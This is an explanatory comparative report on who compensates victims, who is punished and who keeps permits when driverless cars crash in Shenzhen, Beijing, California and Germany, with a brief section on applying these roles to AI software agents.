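# Who answers for driverless cars in Beijing, Shenzhen, California and Germany, and whether the same rules fit software agents

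## The four sets of rules and the parties they name

A driverless car is a motor vehicle whose automated driving system (the hardware and software together) performs the whole driving task for a sustained time. Robotaxis carry passengers in California every day, companies run them on trial in Beijing and Shenzhen, and Germany has had a law for them since 2021. Traffic law in all four places is much older than the technology and gives most of its duties to a driver, who must keep to the speed limit, stop after a crash, pay fines and take points on the licence. If a car with nobody in the driver's seat runs a red light or knocks down a cyclist, someone else has to take on those duties, and legislators in the four places have not all chosen the same party.

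The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), define a "driver" as someone who drives or physically controls an autonomous vehicle while it is not in autonomous mode. Once the system is driving, the car has no driver in that sense, even if a company employee sits behind the wheel monitoring it. The department therefore has to place the duties it imposes on others, chiefly the manufacturer.

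### Levels, operating limits and the safe stop

SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for cars on the road now. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, distinguishes them by what the human still has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must constantly watch the road and the system. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain situations and the human may look away, but when it reaches a limit it signals the human to take over, usually with a few seconds' notice. A Level 4 system detects its own limits and can always bring the car to a safe stop, so it needs no human within those limits. Robotaxis that work only in set areas are Level 4, although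 people often use "robotaxi" to mean Level 5.

The main legal dividing line is between Level 2 and Level 3. California's DMV counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, and Beijing's regulations also start at Level 3, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Passes Regulations to Support, Govern Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2025). A Level 2 car, however capable, is legally an ordinary car with a human driver, so the special rules leave out a great many cars. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that Level 2 functions reached a penetration rate of 70.5 percent among Chinese passenger vehicles in 2026, while the first batch of Level 3 cars had just begun to run in designated areas.

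Similar names for automation levels mean different things in German and Shenzhen law. In the German Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG), "highly or fully automated" driving covers only Level 3, and Level 4 is called "autonomous". The federal government proposed in January 2026 to replace the first phrase with "automated". The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022) recognises conditional, highly automatic and fully automatic driving. A highly automatic car still needs a driver who takes over when the system prompts them. Only a fully automatic car, which can manage all kinds of roads, may operate without a driver. That category appears to correspond to Level 5, so on a literal reading a Level 4 robotaxi registered in Shenzhen needs someone in the driver's seat.

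Engineers design every Level 3 or Level 4 system for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. These operating limits are called its operational design domain. An authority can further restrict where the car may drive. German law allows Level 4 driving only in an operating area that the competent state authority has approved, and in Shenzhen the traffic police designate the roads open to cars without a driver. A car may therefore be technically able to drive on a street where it is not allowed.

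When the car reaches its limits or something breaks, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. Under the German definition, the car stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. It must do the same if it loses the radio link to its remote supervisor. California's DMV used the looser term "low-risk operating condition" until 2026, when it changed the wording to require a stable, stopped condition.

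A stopped car can still be a nuisance or worse. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. Evidently, someone outside the car may still have to act after the system has stopped it as designed.

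### Compensation, punishment and the right to operate

After a crash, the victim claims compensation from a person or an insurer, the police deal with any traffic violation and who is punished for it, and a licensing authority decides who may keep a permit to operate. These are separate matters handled by different institutions, but commentary on driverless cars often treats them as a single question of who is "responsible".

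On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and then fled. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The permit decision therefore depended largely on what Cruise had told its regulator. It did not settle the separate questions of what anyone owed the pedestrian and what offence the human driver had committed.

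Under fault liability, a person pays for harm they caused on purpose or through carelessness. The victim normally has to prove this, but a legislature can reverse the burden. German law, for example, presumes that the driver was at fault until the driver shows they took proper care. Under strict liability, a person must compensate the victim even if they did nothing wrong. The standard example is the German keeper (Halter), who runs a vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, and is often but not always its owner. The keeper pays for harm that arises from the vehicle's operation, generally even if a technical defect caused it.

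Recourse is the right of someone who has compensated a victim to recover the money from whoever caused the harm. Shenzhen's regulations give this right to a driver or owner who has paid, allowing them to claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car caused the damage. A rule that makes the owner compensate the victim may therefore still leave the manufacturer bearing the cost, depending on how easily the owner can prove the defect.

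Strict liability is also a reason to treat punishment separately from compensation. A keeper may have to pay compensation without having done anything wrong, and nobody would want to fine that keeper or put points on their licence. The usual penalties also do not always suit the new parties. When a car without a driver breaks a traffic rule in Shenzhen, the police punish its owner and manager, but the regulations do not impose the demerit points that a human driver would get. In California, a police officer can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's paper.

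### The four regimes

Beijing and Shenzhen run city pilots. California has a statewide permit system, and Germany has a national law under which state authorities approve the operating areas.

| Place | Instrument | In force | Where it applies | Main parties named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Regulations on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles | 1 August 2022 | The special economic zone; cars without a driver only on designated roads and in designated areas | Driver, owner, manager, manufacturer, seller, transport operator, applicant for a trial |
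| Beijing | Autonomous Vehicle Regulations | 1 April 2025 | Areas and roads that the city government opens | Pilot operator, safety officer, platform monitor, driver of a private car, manufacturer |
| California | Vehicle Code section 38750 and DMV regulations (Articles 3.7 and 3.8) | Statute passed in 2012; current regulations adopted 28 April 2026, some provisions phased in | Public roads statewide, within the terms of each permit | Manufacturer, test driver, remote driver, remote assistant, end user, passenger |
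| Germany | Road Traffic Act (StVG) sections 1d to 1l, with the implementing ordinance (AFGBV) | Act of 2021; ordinance of 2022 | Nationwide, but each vehicle only in an approved operating area | Keeper, technical supervisor, manufacturer |

Shenzhen's legislators focused mostly on who pays and who gets punished. Both fall on the driver if there is one in the car, and otherwise on the owner and the "manager", meaning whoever has charge of the vehicle, a role similar to the German keeper. The regulations cover remote supervision in much less detail. They list remote takeover as one way to reduce the danger when a car is in trouble, but give no title or duties to the person who would take over.

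It is also unclear how many cars this part of the regulations governs. It applies to lawfully registered vehicles, while cars in road tests and demonstrations run on temporary plates. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress left violations and crashes during those trials to separate provisions. Much of the city's driverless activity takes place under trial rules. The district of Pingshan, for instance, issued measures in 2026 for tests and paid pilots with nobody in the driver's seat. Whether Shenzhen's rule that "the owner pays" covers a robotaxi therefore depends on which kind of plate it carries.

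Beijing's regulations, by contrast, describe the human supervisors in some detail but leave open who answers to the victim of a crash. Under the Beijing Municipal People's Congress's *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (Autonomous Vehicle Regulations, 2024), companies move from road tests through demonstrations to what the regulations call road application pilots. A company that runs such a pilot must provide safety officers and platform safety monitors. A safety officer who sits in the car is the safety driver, while the monitor works from the operator's monitoring platform. Both must watch the traffic around the vehicle, issue warnings, take over control when necessary and help the police after a crash. The regulations contain no rule on compensation. For violations and crashes, Article 31 refers the traffic police to the relevant national provisions.

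California's rules focus on the manufacturer. The term covers companies that build whole cars, companies that fit driving technology to other companies' cars, and any firm that controls either of them or belongs to the same group. The legislature first allowed testing with a driver in a 2012 statute. The DMV issued regulations for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless operation in 2018, and made a major revision on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, some parts of the revision applied at once and others took effect later.

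Under the revised text, a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates from outside the vehicle in real time, whereas a remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal but does not drive it. An end user is a registered owner or lessee other than the manufacturer. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but has no part in operating it. The DMV regulates permission to be on the road, while compensation falls largely under the state's general law.

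Germany added rules for driverless cars to its existing Road Traffic Act. Section 1d, reprinted in Haufe's *Verkehrsvorschriften*, defines the vehicles covered as those that perform the driving task without a person driving. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance of 24 June 2022 that the legislature amended in May 2026, sets out the details of approval and operation. Germany kept the keeper's strict liability unchanged but added a technical supervisor, who must be able to switch the vehicle off during operation and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor must be a natural person, so a company cannot fill the role itself.

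The amount of driving done under each set of rules varies widely. In California, 36 companies hold permits for testing with a driver, and Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers on board. China has opened over 57,000 kilometres of road for testing and demonstration. Germany arguably has the most complete statute of the four, but very little traffic under it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had arrived in significant numbers. It also found that Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which had won approval for Level 3 systems, announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and weak demand. German courts have had few chances to apply the rules to a Level 4 crash.

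### The national law above Beijing and Shenzhen

China's Road Traffic Safety Law, in force since 2004, ranks above the regulations of both cities. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler warns against treating it as authoritative, local regulations must conform to higher law, but a special economic zone may adapt national law on certain points within its territory. Shenzhen is such a zone and Beijing is not, which probably partly explains why Shenzhen wrote its own rules on payment and punishment while Beijing referred to the national ones.

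In *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, Yu, Zhu and Zheng defend letting cities regulate before the national government. They argue that a national law would have been premature because the technology was immature, commercial experience was limited, and the subject overlapped with insurance, product, criminal and even mapping law. Local rules could provide experience at lower risk. They acknowledge that other Chinese scholars wanted to follow Germany and legislate nationally as soon as possible. Baidu and Huawei, which both have an interest in the outcome, funded research behind the article, and it discusses Beijing's 2024 draft, not the final text.

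China's national legislature gave a first reading on 25 August 2026 to a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which includes nine articles on automated vehicles. It was still a draft in late November. The revision would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the system is driving. If it passes in that form, the new rule would apply under Beijing's Article 31 without amendment, because that article already refers to national law. Shenzhen's regulations would conflict with the new rule, because they punish the owner and manager. Whether the city could keep its own rule would depend on the extent of its power to adapt national law.

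### Software agents

A software agent is an AI system that works on a task for a user by acting in other systems, such as by sending, buying, booking or deleting things. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a flight, an agent that buys the ticket spends someone's money. If it picks the wrong date and the fare is non-refundable, someone bears the loss.

A software agent usually involves three parties. The developer makes the underlying model. The deployer builds the agent on that model and runs it as a product or service. The user is the person or business for whom the agent acts. One company can be both developer and deployer, and a business that sets up an agent for its own staff may be both deployer and user. The agent's actions also affect others, such as an airline, the recipient of a mistaken email or the owner of a deleted file, who may never have agreed to deal with an agent.

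The comparison between driverless cars and software agents is attractive because legislators have already had to replace the human driver in law. A driverless car acts without step-by-step human control and can neither pay damages nor be deterred by a fine, so they had to divide the driver's duties among the people and companies around it. Several of the resulting roles have obvious counterparts for software agents. A user who approves each step of an agent's work is something like a safety driver, and one who only states a goal and waits is more like a passenger who has entered a destination. A deployer that keeps thousands of agents running resembles a fleet operator.

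Software agents resemble driverless cars less closely in registration, insurance and oversight. A car on a public road has a number plate, a registered owner, usually an insurer, and an authority that can order it off the road. An agent can start work without any of these. It may also act in many systems at once, where no regulator has set an operating area and where stopping halfway through a task can leave things worse than finishing it.

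## Who compensates the injured person first

An injured person usually needs money long before anyone knows why the car failed to stop. The law can help by naming someone who must pay first, whether or not they caused the crash, and leaving the question of cause for later. Germany does this fully and Shenzhen does it in part. Beijing relies on national law, which is more generous to cyclists and pedestrians than to other motorists. California has no special rule, so the victim has to show from the start that somebody was careless or that the car was defective.

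### Shenzhen: the driver, or else the owner and manager

Under Article 53 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's regulations, the driver compensates the injured person, or the owner and manager do if there is no driver. This rule applies only where "the responsibility shall be borne by the ICV" (intelligent connected vehicle, the usual Chinese term for an automated car).

Article 53 settles who pays on the car's side, but the regulations contain no test for whether the car's side is responsible. Police and courts have to take that test from national traffic law. If a cyclist and a driverless car collide at a junction, national law determines how much of the loss falls on the car's side, and Article 53 makes the owner and manager pay that amount. It does not divide the amount between them if they are different people.

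As written, this rule is hard on drivers because it makes no exception for crashes that happen while the system is driving. Someone who buys a Level 3 car and uses the system where the manual allows it still pays if the software misjudges a gap and the car hits a pedestrian.

Under Article 54, the person who has already paid can recover money from the manufacturer or seller only for damage caused by a defect in the car, and must show that the defect caused it. If the car was not defective, or nobody can show that it was, the person who paid bears the cost. Article 54 does not mention the company that supplied the driving software, which matters if a carmaker bought the system from someone else.

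Insurance covers some of the compensation. To register an automated car in Shenzhen, the owner needs the compulsory traffic accident policy that every motor vehicle in China must have, third-party liability insurance and, if the car carries people, passenger cover. The regulations set no minimum sum for the third-party policy.

Article 34 requires a driver in a registered Level 4 car, and under Article 53 that driver pays. Some summaries get this wrong. Zhang, Zhu and Xu, partners at a Chinese law firm, write in *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* that the owner or operation manager bears primary liability for driverless cars at Levels 4 and 5. Their reading fits what most people mean by a robotaxi.

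### Shenzhen's test and demonstration cars

Under Articles 19 and 50, these payment rules do not cover cars on temporary trial plates. According to the Shenzhen transport bureau's explanatory note on a planned revision, those cars follow separate rules that four city departments issued on 20 October 2022.

The bureau's consultation draft of that revision, written to take effect in 2025, does not say who pays. Under its Article 37 the traffic police establish who was responsible for the crash, and national statutes and judicial interpretations determine the compensation. The drafters put their effort into making sure that money would be available:

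- The company that applies for a trial must have enough means to compensate for injuries and damage.
- It must show at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance for each car, or a guarantee letter for the same amount.
- If it carries passengers, it must also show cover of at least 2 million yuan per seat or per person.
- If several companies run a demonstration together, they must agree in writing how to divide liability among themselves.

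The draft also defines the applicant as the body that organises the trial and "bears corresponding responsibility". So for a car on temporary plates, the insurer or guarantor probably pays first and the applicant covers the rest. But this is an inference from the draft and national law, and a victim's lawyer would have to argue it.

### Beijing and the national rule

Beijing drafted a rule like Shenzhen's but didn't adopt it. Its June 2024 draft, as quoted by Yu and colleagues, would have required the owner or manager to compensate for damage attributable to the car while its system was active, and then allowed them to recover from the manufacturer, the seller or anyone else responsible. The city's explanatory note listed rules on accident responsibility among the draft's contents. The Beijing Municipal People's Congress left the clause out of the regulations it passed that December, and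 MLex's *Chinese capital expands autonomous vehicle use, defers liability decision* (2025) described the city as "stepping back" from settling liability locally.

Beijing most likely deleted the draft's payment clause because, unlike Shenzhen, it has no power to adapt national law. Yu and colleagues say a city without that power risks contradicting national law on subjects such as compulsory insurance and no-fault liability. They also worry about differences between cities' rules. In Shanghai's Pudong New Area, which does have the power, the company that owns a driverless car pays first, whereas Shenzhen names the owner and manager. Shortly before the deletion, Yu and colleagues nonetheless praised Beijing's clause as more comprehensive than the other cities' rules.

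The remaining Beijing provisions concern ability to pay. A company that wants to run a pilot must show that it can bear liability and must buy the compulsory policy, carrier's liability insurance and supplementary commercial insurance. The carrier's policy matters because the compulsory one protects people outside the insured car but generally not those riding in it.

For the payment itself, a victim in Beijing has to look to Article 76 of the national Road Traffic Safety Law. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to limits that have totalled 200,000 yuan per accident since 2020. What happens to the rest depends on whom the car hit:

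- If it hit a pedestrian or cyclist who did nothing wrong, the motor vehicle's side pays everything.
- If there is evidence that the pedestrian or cyclist was also at fault, the motor vehicle's side pays less, according to the degree of fault.
- If the motor vehicle's side was not at fault at all, it still pays up to 10 percent, unless the pedestrian or cyclist caused the collision deliberately.
- If it hit another motor vehicle, each side pays according to its own fault.

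A cyclist hit by a robotaxi therefore has a strong claim even when nobody can explain what the software did. A motorist's claim is weaker because it depends on a finding of fault, and Article 76 was written for vehicles with a human driver whose conduct the police could judge.

Article 76 also leaves open who "the motor vehicle's side" is when one company owns the car, another runs it and a third wrote the software. Article 1209 of the Civil Code partly answers this. When someone other than the owner or manager is using the vehicle, the user pays, and the owner or manager pays only for their own fault. The legislature had rented and borrowed cars in mind. A robotaxi passenger who has only entered a destination hardly counts as a user in this sense, so the operator is the obvious candidate.

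The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and three other national ministries took the same approach in their own pilot. They issued a guide in November 2023 for production cars with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and selected nine companies to take part in June 2024. The guide requires the "user entity" to be a company or other legal person, so a private buyer cannot be one. If a car injures someone while the system is active, the insurers pay up to their limits, and the user entity pays whatever else the car's side owes under Article 76. The user entity must carry at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance per car on top of the compulsory policy.

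The user entity may then recover from anyone whose fault contributed to the crash. The guide lists the carmaker, the developer of the driving system, the suppliers of infrastructure and equipment, and the safety officer. This list is longer than Shenzhen's "manufacturer or seller", and recovery depends on fault rather than on a defect, as it does in Shenzhen. The guide is binding only for cars in the national pilot, which is separate from Beijing's city pilots. Article 76 and the Civil Code apply to a Beijing robotaxi outside the national pilot.

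The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would probably not change who compensates the victim. The rule that, according to RTHK's *Automated driving comes into view in law update* (2026), "lays blame for traffic violations on the carmaker" concerns only punishment. According to the *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial guide to the draft, the general articles on crashes would still govern liability, and the new chapter adds only that automated cars need compulsory insurance under measures the State Council will issue. Public comment on the draft closed on 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026), so the text may still change.

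### Germany: the keeper, whatever went wrong

Section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable, whether a human or a system was driving. The victim has to show only that the vehicle's operation caused the harm and how large the loss is. The rule predates driving software and hardly needed changing for it.

The keeper's main defence is force majeure, an outside event so extraordinary that nobody could have foreseen or prevented it. A sensor fault or software error does not qualify because it comes from inside the vehicle. The keeper can also point to the victim's own carelessness, which reduces the claim under section 9.

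Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour are normally exempt from strict liability. In 2021 the legislature removed this exemption for vehicles that are driving autonomously. Without that change, it would have covered slow driverless shuttles.

Section 18 makes the driver liable alongside the keeper, but only for fault, which the law presumes. This still applies at Level 3, because the person who switches on the system remains the legal driver while it drives. A Level 4 car has no driver, so the victim has one fewer person to claim against. The technical supervisor does not take the driver's place under section 18, so a victim who claims against the supervisor personally must prove fault under ordinary negligence law.

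Strict liability caps what the victim can claim. Under section 12, a keeper normally owes no more than 5 million euros for all deaths and injuries in one accident and 1 million for property damage. The legislature doubled both caps, to 10 million and 2 million, for harm that results from the use of an automated or autonomous driving function. Fault-based liability under the Civil Code is not capped, so a victim whose losses exceed the caps can still pursue a careless keeper or manufacturer for the rest.

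In practice the keeper rarely pays personally. Keepers must insure their vehicles, and the keeper of a Level 4 vehicle must extend the policy to the technical supervisor. The minimum cover for personal injury is 7.5 million euros, but the keeper of an automated car can be liable for up to 10 million, so after a very large accident a keeper with only the minimum cover could owe the difference. Section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act lets the victim claim directly from the insurer without suing the keeper. Once the insurer has paid, it takes over any claims the keeper has against others, including the manufacturer.

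### California: no special rule, but proof of funds

California's legislature has not written a compensation rule for automated vehicles. To recover damages, a victim must show either a lack of ordinary care (negligence) or a defect (product liability).

California Vehicle Code section 38750 defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody sits there, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. A test driver is therefore the operator even while the system drives, and so is a private car owner who switches on the system from the driver's seat. A robotaxi passenger is very unlikely to be the operator, because the California DMV defines passengers as people who do not engage the technology. The operator would then be the company that runs the service.

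The statute's definition helps a victim identify a defendant, but the statute attaches no duty of compensation to it. She must still prove that the defendant was careless, and it is largely an open question how a court should measure care when software is driving. The court could ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing, testing and supervising the system, which would require evidence from expert witnesses and internal documents. Or it could compare what the car did with what a careful human driver would have done, which is far easier for a victim to argue.

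In California, owner liability does not guarantee the injured person full compensation. A car's owner is liable for the negligence of someone who drives it with permission, but only up to a low statutory limit, and a driverless car may have no human driver.

To make sure that manufacturers can pay claims, California requires them to show insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance of 5 million dollars before they test or deploy automated vehicles. Ordinary drivers there have needed cover of only 30,000 dollars per injured person since 2025. But as the statute is worded, the 5 million dollars applies to the manufacturer and not to each car, so a company with a thousand robotaxis needs the same proof as a company with one. The requirement also does not make a claim easier to win. An injured person generally has to obtain a judgment against the insured company before suing its insurer, although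 many cases settle earlier.

### A cyclist with a loss of 1.2 million euros

Suppose a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat misclassifies a cyclist as part of the background and hits her while she is riding lawfully. Her treatment, care and lost earnings come to 1.2 million euros (about 9.6 million yuan at eight yuan to the euro, or roughly 1.4 million dollars).

| Place | Who pays her | What she must prove | Who bears the cost in the end |
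|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, registered car | The insurers, then the owner and manager | The collision and her loss | Insurers, owner and manager, unless they can show a defect and recover from the manufacturer or seller |
| Shenzhen, trial plates | The insurer or guarantor, then most likely the company that applied for the trial | The collision and her loss | That company and its insurer, subject to defect claims and any agreement with its partners |
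| Beijing | The insurers, then most likely the pilot operator | The collision and her loss | The operator and its insurer, unless they can recover from the manufacturer or another party |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, on a direct claim | That the car's operation injured her, and her loss | The insurer, unless it can show a defect and recover from the manufacturer |
| California | The company that runs the taxi, or its insurer | Carelessness or a defect, that this caused her injury, and her loss | The company and its insurer, which may have claims against suppliers |

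Under the Chinese rules the cyclist has to prove little, but the insurance may fall well short of her loss. The compulsory policy pays at most 200,000 yuan. If the taxi carries the 5 million yuan of cover that the national pilot requires, and that Shenzhen's draft would require for trials, the insurers together pay about 5.2 million, which leaves 4.4 million yuan uninsured. A large robotaxi company can pay that, and the rules on trials and pilots seem designed to keep out companies that could not. The owner of a single registered car might not have the money, and the cyclist would then bear nearly half of her loss even though her claim is valid.

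In Germany the whole sum is well within both the ceiling and the minimum insurance. She and the insurer would mainly dispute the size of her loss, as after any other road accident. The perception error comes up only when the insurer considers whether to pursue the manufacturer.

The Californian cyclist has the hardest case to prove. If she wins, she will probably have the easiest time collecting, because 1.4 million dollars is well below the required 5 million and robotaxi companies tend to have wealthy parent companies. She can argue that a careful driver would have seen her. The company can reply that it tested the system thoroughly and that no system detects everything. If she relies on product liability instead, the company may argue that it supplied no product, since it sells rides and keeps the cars.

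She would receive less if she had ridden through a red light and the taxi had done everything right. A Chinese court could still award her up to 10 percent, or about 960,000 yuan. A German court would weigh her fault against the inherent danger of operating a car, and might award her a small share or nothing. In California she would have no claim, because the company was not careless and the car was not defective.

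### Should the keeper pay first?

The person or company that keeps the car on the road pays the injured person first, then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the harm. Germany, Pudong and the national pilot take this approach, as does Shenzhen for its driverless cars. Beijing's abandoned draft did too.

This arrangement works well for the injured person. She can trace the keeper, and usually an insurer, from the number plate, while the companies that built the sensors, maps and software may be spread over several countries. She can be paid without anyone first establishing whether the system was on at impact. The technical dispute is left to the insurer and the manufacturer, who can both afford experts and may face each other again over later crashes. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's local rules make the people closest to the car's use pay first and recover for defects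 afterwards, and leave the basis of the manufacturer's own liability unchanged.

Keepers also influence safety more than one might expect. In Shenzhen the owner and manager must maintain the driving system regularly. In the national pilot, the user entity decides whether to install an approved software update. A fleet operator chooses where and when its cars drive, and can keep them in the depot during a snowstorm.

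The objection is that none of this would have helped the cyclist. The taxi failed to detect her because of how its software was designed or trained, and a keeper who merely bought the car could not have changed that. Yu and colleagues report that, for this reason, some Chinese scholars want the manufacturer to pay. These scholars argue that the user is now a passenger who trusts a legally approved machine, while the manufacturer brought the technology together, has the capital and is the easiest party to identify.

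Recourse is supposed to meet this objection, but it may not. To recover, the keeper or insurer generally has to prove a defect, and a single failure to detect a cyclist does not necessarily prove one. A system could cause far fewer crashes than human drivers do and still occasionally fail to detect someone. If courts decide that such a system is not defective, keepers and their insurers bear the cost of its remaining crashes. The manufacturer is affected only indirectly, when insurers charge more to cover its models and buyers notice. If a claim is small, it may not be worth investigating the software at all.

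How much this matters depends on who the keeper is. If the company that developed the system also runs the fleet, it pays for its own mistakes and hardly needs recourse. Yu and colleagues make a similar point in favour of the category "owner or manager", because it can include a manufacturer that operates its own cars, a separate operator or a private owner. The objection is strongest for a private owner in Shenzhen, who faces unlimited liability, may have too little insurance, and must then take a carmaker to court over software they have never seen.

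Making the keeper pay first also need not protect the manufacturer. In Germany and under China's Civil Code, the cyclist can claim directly from the manufacturer if she proves a defect, so the keeper is an additional person to claim from. Legislators who worry about manufacturers' incentives could leave the keeper's duty unchanged and make recourse easier, for instance by extending it to software suppliers, as the national pilot does, or by easing the keeper's burden of proving a defect.

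## The person in the driver's seat

Many self-driving cars still have someone behind the wheel. This may be a safety driver, whom a company pays to watch the car during a trial, or an owner using a Level 3 system on the motorway. Either can end up answering for the software's mistake. How easily that happens depends largely on whether the law allowed them to look away from the road.

### What the law asks of them

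Shenzhen requires the most attention from drivers. Under Article 35 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's regulations, the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 car in automatic mode must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time. They must take over immediately when the car prompts them to, or when it is "in a state not suitable for automatic driving", which they may have to notice for themselves. These are roughly the duties of a Level 2 driver, and they remove most of the benefit a Level 3 system is supposed to offer.

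Under Article 51, the traffic police punish the driver if the car breaks a traffic rule, with no exception for violations the system committed. The waiver of demerit points covers only cars without a driver, so a driver presumably gets the points as well. The driver also has to compensate anyone the car injures.

Beijing's safety officers have a similar duty to watch the traffic. The separate national pilot requires the safety officer to be in the driver's seat even if the car is Level 4, according to a commentary on the pilot notice by Duan, Wang, Hu and Cai (2023) of the law firm Han Kun.

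California treats the test driver as an employee with a risky job. The California DMV's January 2026 draft rules require the test driver to monitor the road, supervise the system and be capable of taking over immediately. Test drivers must also know the system's limits and obey traffic law whether or not the system is driving, unless someone's safety requires otherwise. A manufacturer may test only on the condition that these duties are met, so a test driver who stops watching also puts the company's permit at risk.

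A manufacturer's test drivers must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. They must also have no conviction for drink or drug driving in the previous ten years. The manufacturer must enrol them in a state programme that notifies employers of changes in their driving records, and must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. Training includes instruction at the wheel from an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The rules limit working hours only for people who test heavy vehicles, which seems odd given what experiments show about long periods of watching.

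In Germany, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, in force since 2017, allows the driver of a Level 3 car to turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, as long as they stay alert enough to resume control. They must resume control without culpable delay when the system prompts them, or when they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. The legislative materials give other drivers honking at the car as an example of such circumstances.

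The statute does not list permitted activities. Reading a message is probably fine, but sleeping is not, because a sleeper may miss a request to take over. Noise-cancelling headphones are harder to judge. Section 1a requires the car to be able to recognise when a human has to take over and to give the driver perceptible notice with enough time to respond.

### How permission to look away changes the fault

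Suppose a car hits a stationary van while the person in the driver's seat is reading a message. The car gave no warning, and nothing outside it suggested a problem.

| Person in the seat | Was reading a breach of duty? | Where that leaves them |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | Yes | At fault, much as if they had been steering |
| Level 3 driver in Shenzhen | Yes, because Article 35 requires constant monitoring | Liable to punishment if the car broke a traffic rule, and to the victim for the car's share of the loss |
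| Test driver in California | Yes | Open to a negligence claim, while the manufacturer risks its permit |
| Level 3 driver in Germany | No, if they used the system as intended and stayed ready to respond | Able to rebut the presumption of fault, although the keeper still has to compensate the victim |

In Germany, the victim's lawyer would have to look for some other fault, such as switching the system on where the manual ruled it out or ignoring an earlier request to take over. The law presumes the driver's fault, so the driver must show that nothing had required them to take back control. A fine is also hard to justify, because a German traffic penalty requires at least negligence, and a driver who did what section 1b allows has not been negligent.

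The Shenzhen driver cannot give that answer, but can still argue that watching would have made no difference, since a person who looks up half a second before a collision can rarely prevent it. That argument might help against a charge of causing injury through negligence, but not against Article 51, which holds the driver responsible for the car's violation regardless of what they could have done about it.

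Some Chinese criminal lawyers think that the person in the seat should face less blame. Wei Chao (2024), a law lecturer at Soochow University, applies the principle of reliance, under which a person may normally assume that others will follow the rules. He argues that users of an automated car cannot foresee that it will break traffic law, so they should not be criminally liable when it does. In an article on manufacturers' criminal liability, Pi Yong reaches a similar conclusion under existing law. He argues that, without a special statutory rule, someone who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, does not commit the crime of causing a traffic accident. He also warns against setting the duty of care too high. Both arguments are stronger where the law permits inattention, because a driver who is required to monitor the road cannot easily claim to have relied on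 the car.

### The February 2026 guiding case

On 13 February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published five guiding cases on road safety crimes. One concerned a man called Wang, who switched on his car's assisted driving after drinking, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). An illegally installed device made the system falsely register a driver at the controls, and Wang moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police.

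A court in Zhejiang province had convicted him of dangerous driving in September 2025 and sentenced him to one month and 15 days of criminal detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. He did not appeal. Evelyn (2026) reported in *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* that the legal question was whether a man who was not physically controlling the car could commit that crime. The Supreme People's Court answered that an assisted driving system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject". Lower courts are to refer to the judgment in similar cases, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026).

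Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a similar case in which a man called Duan, from Jiangsu province, fell asleep drunk while his car was driving on a motorway under driver assistance. The car travelled more than 100 kilometres before stopping in a traffic lane, where it caused a collision that injured several people. Duan received the same detention and fine as Wang, and also had to pay civil compensation. This form of dangerous driving consists of being drunk in charge of a moving car, whether or not it crashes.

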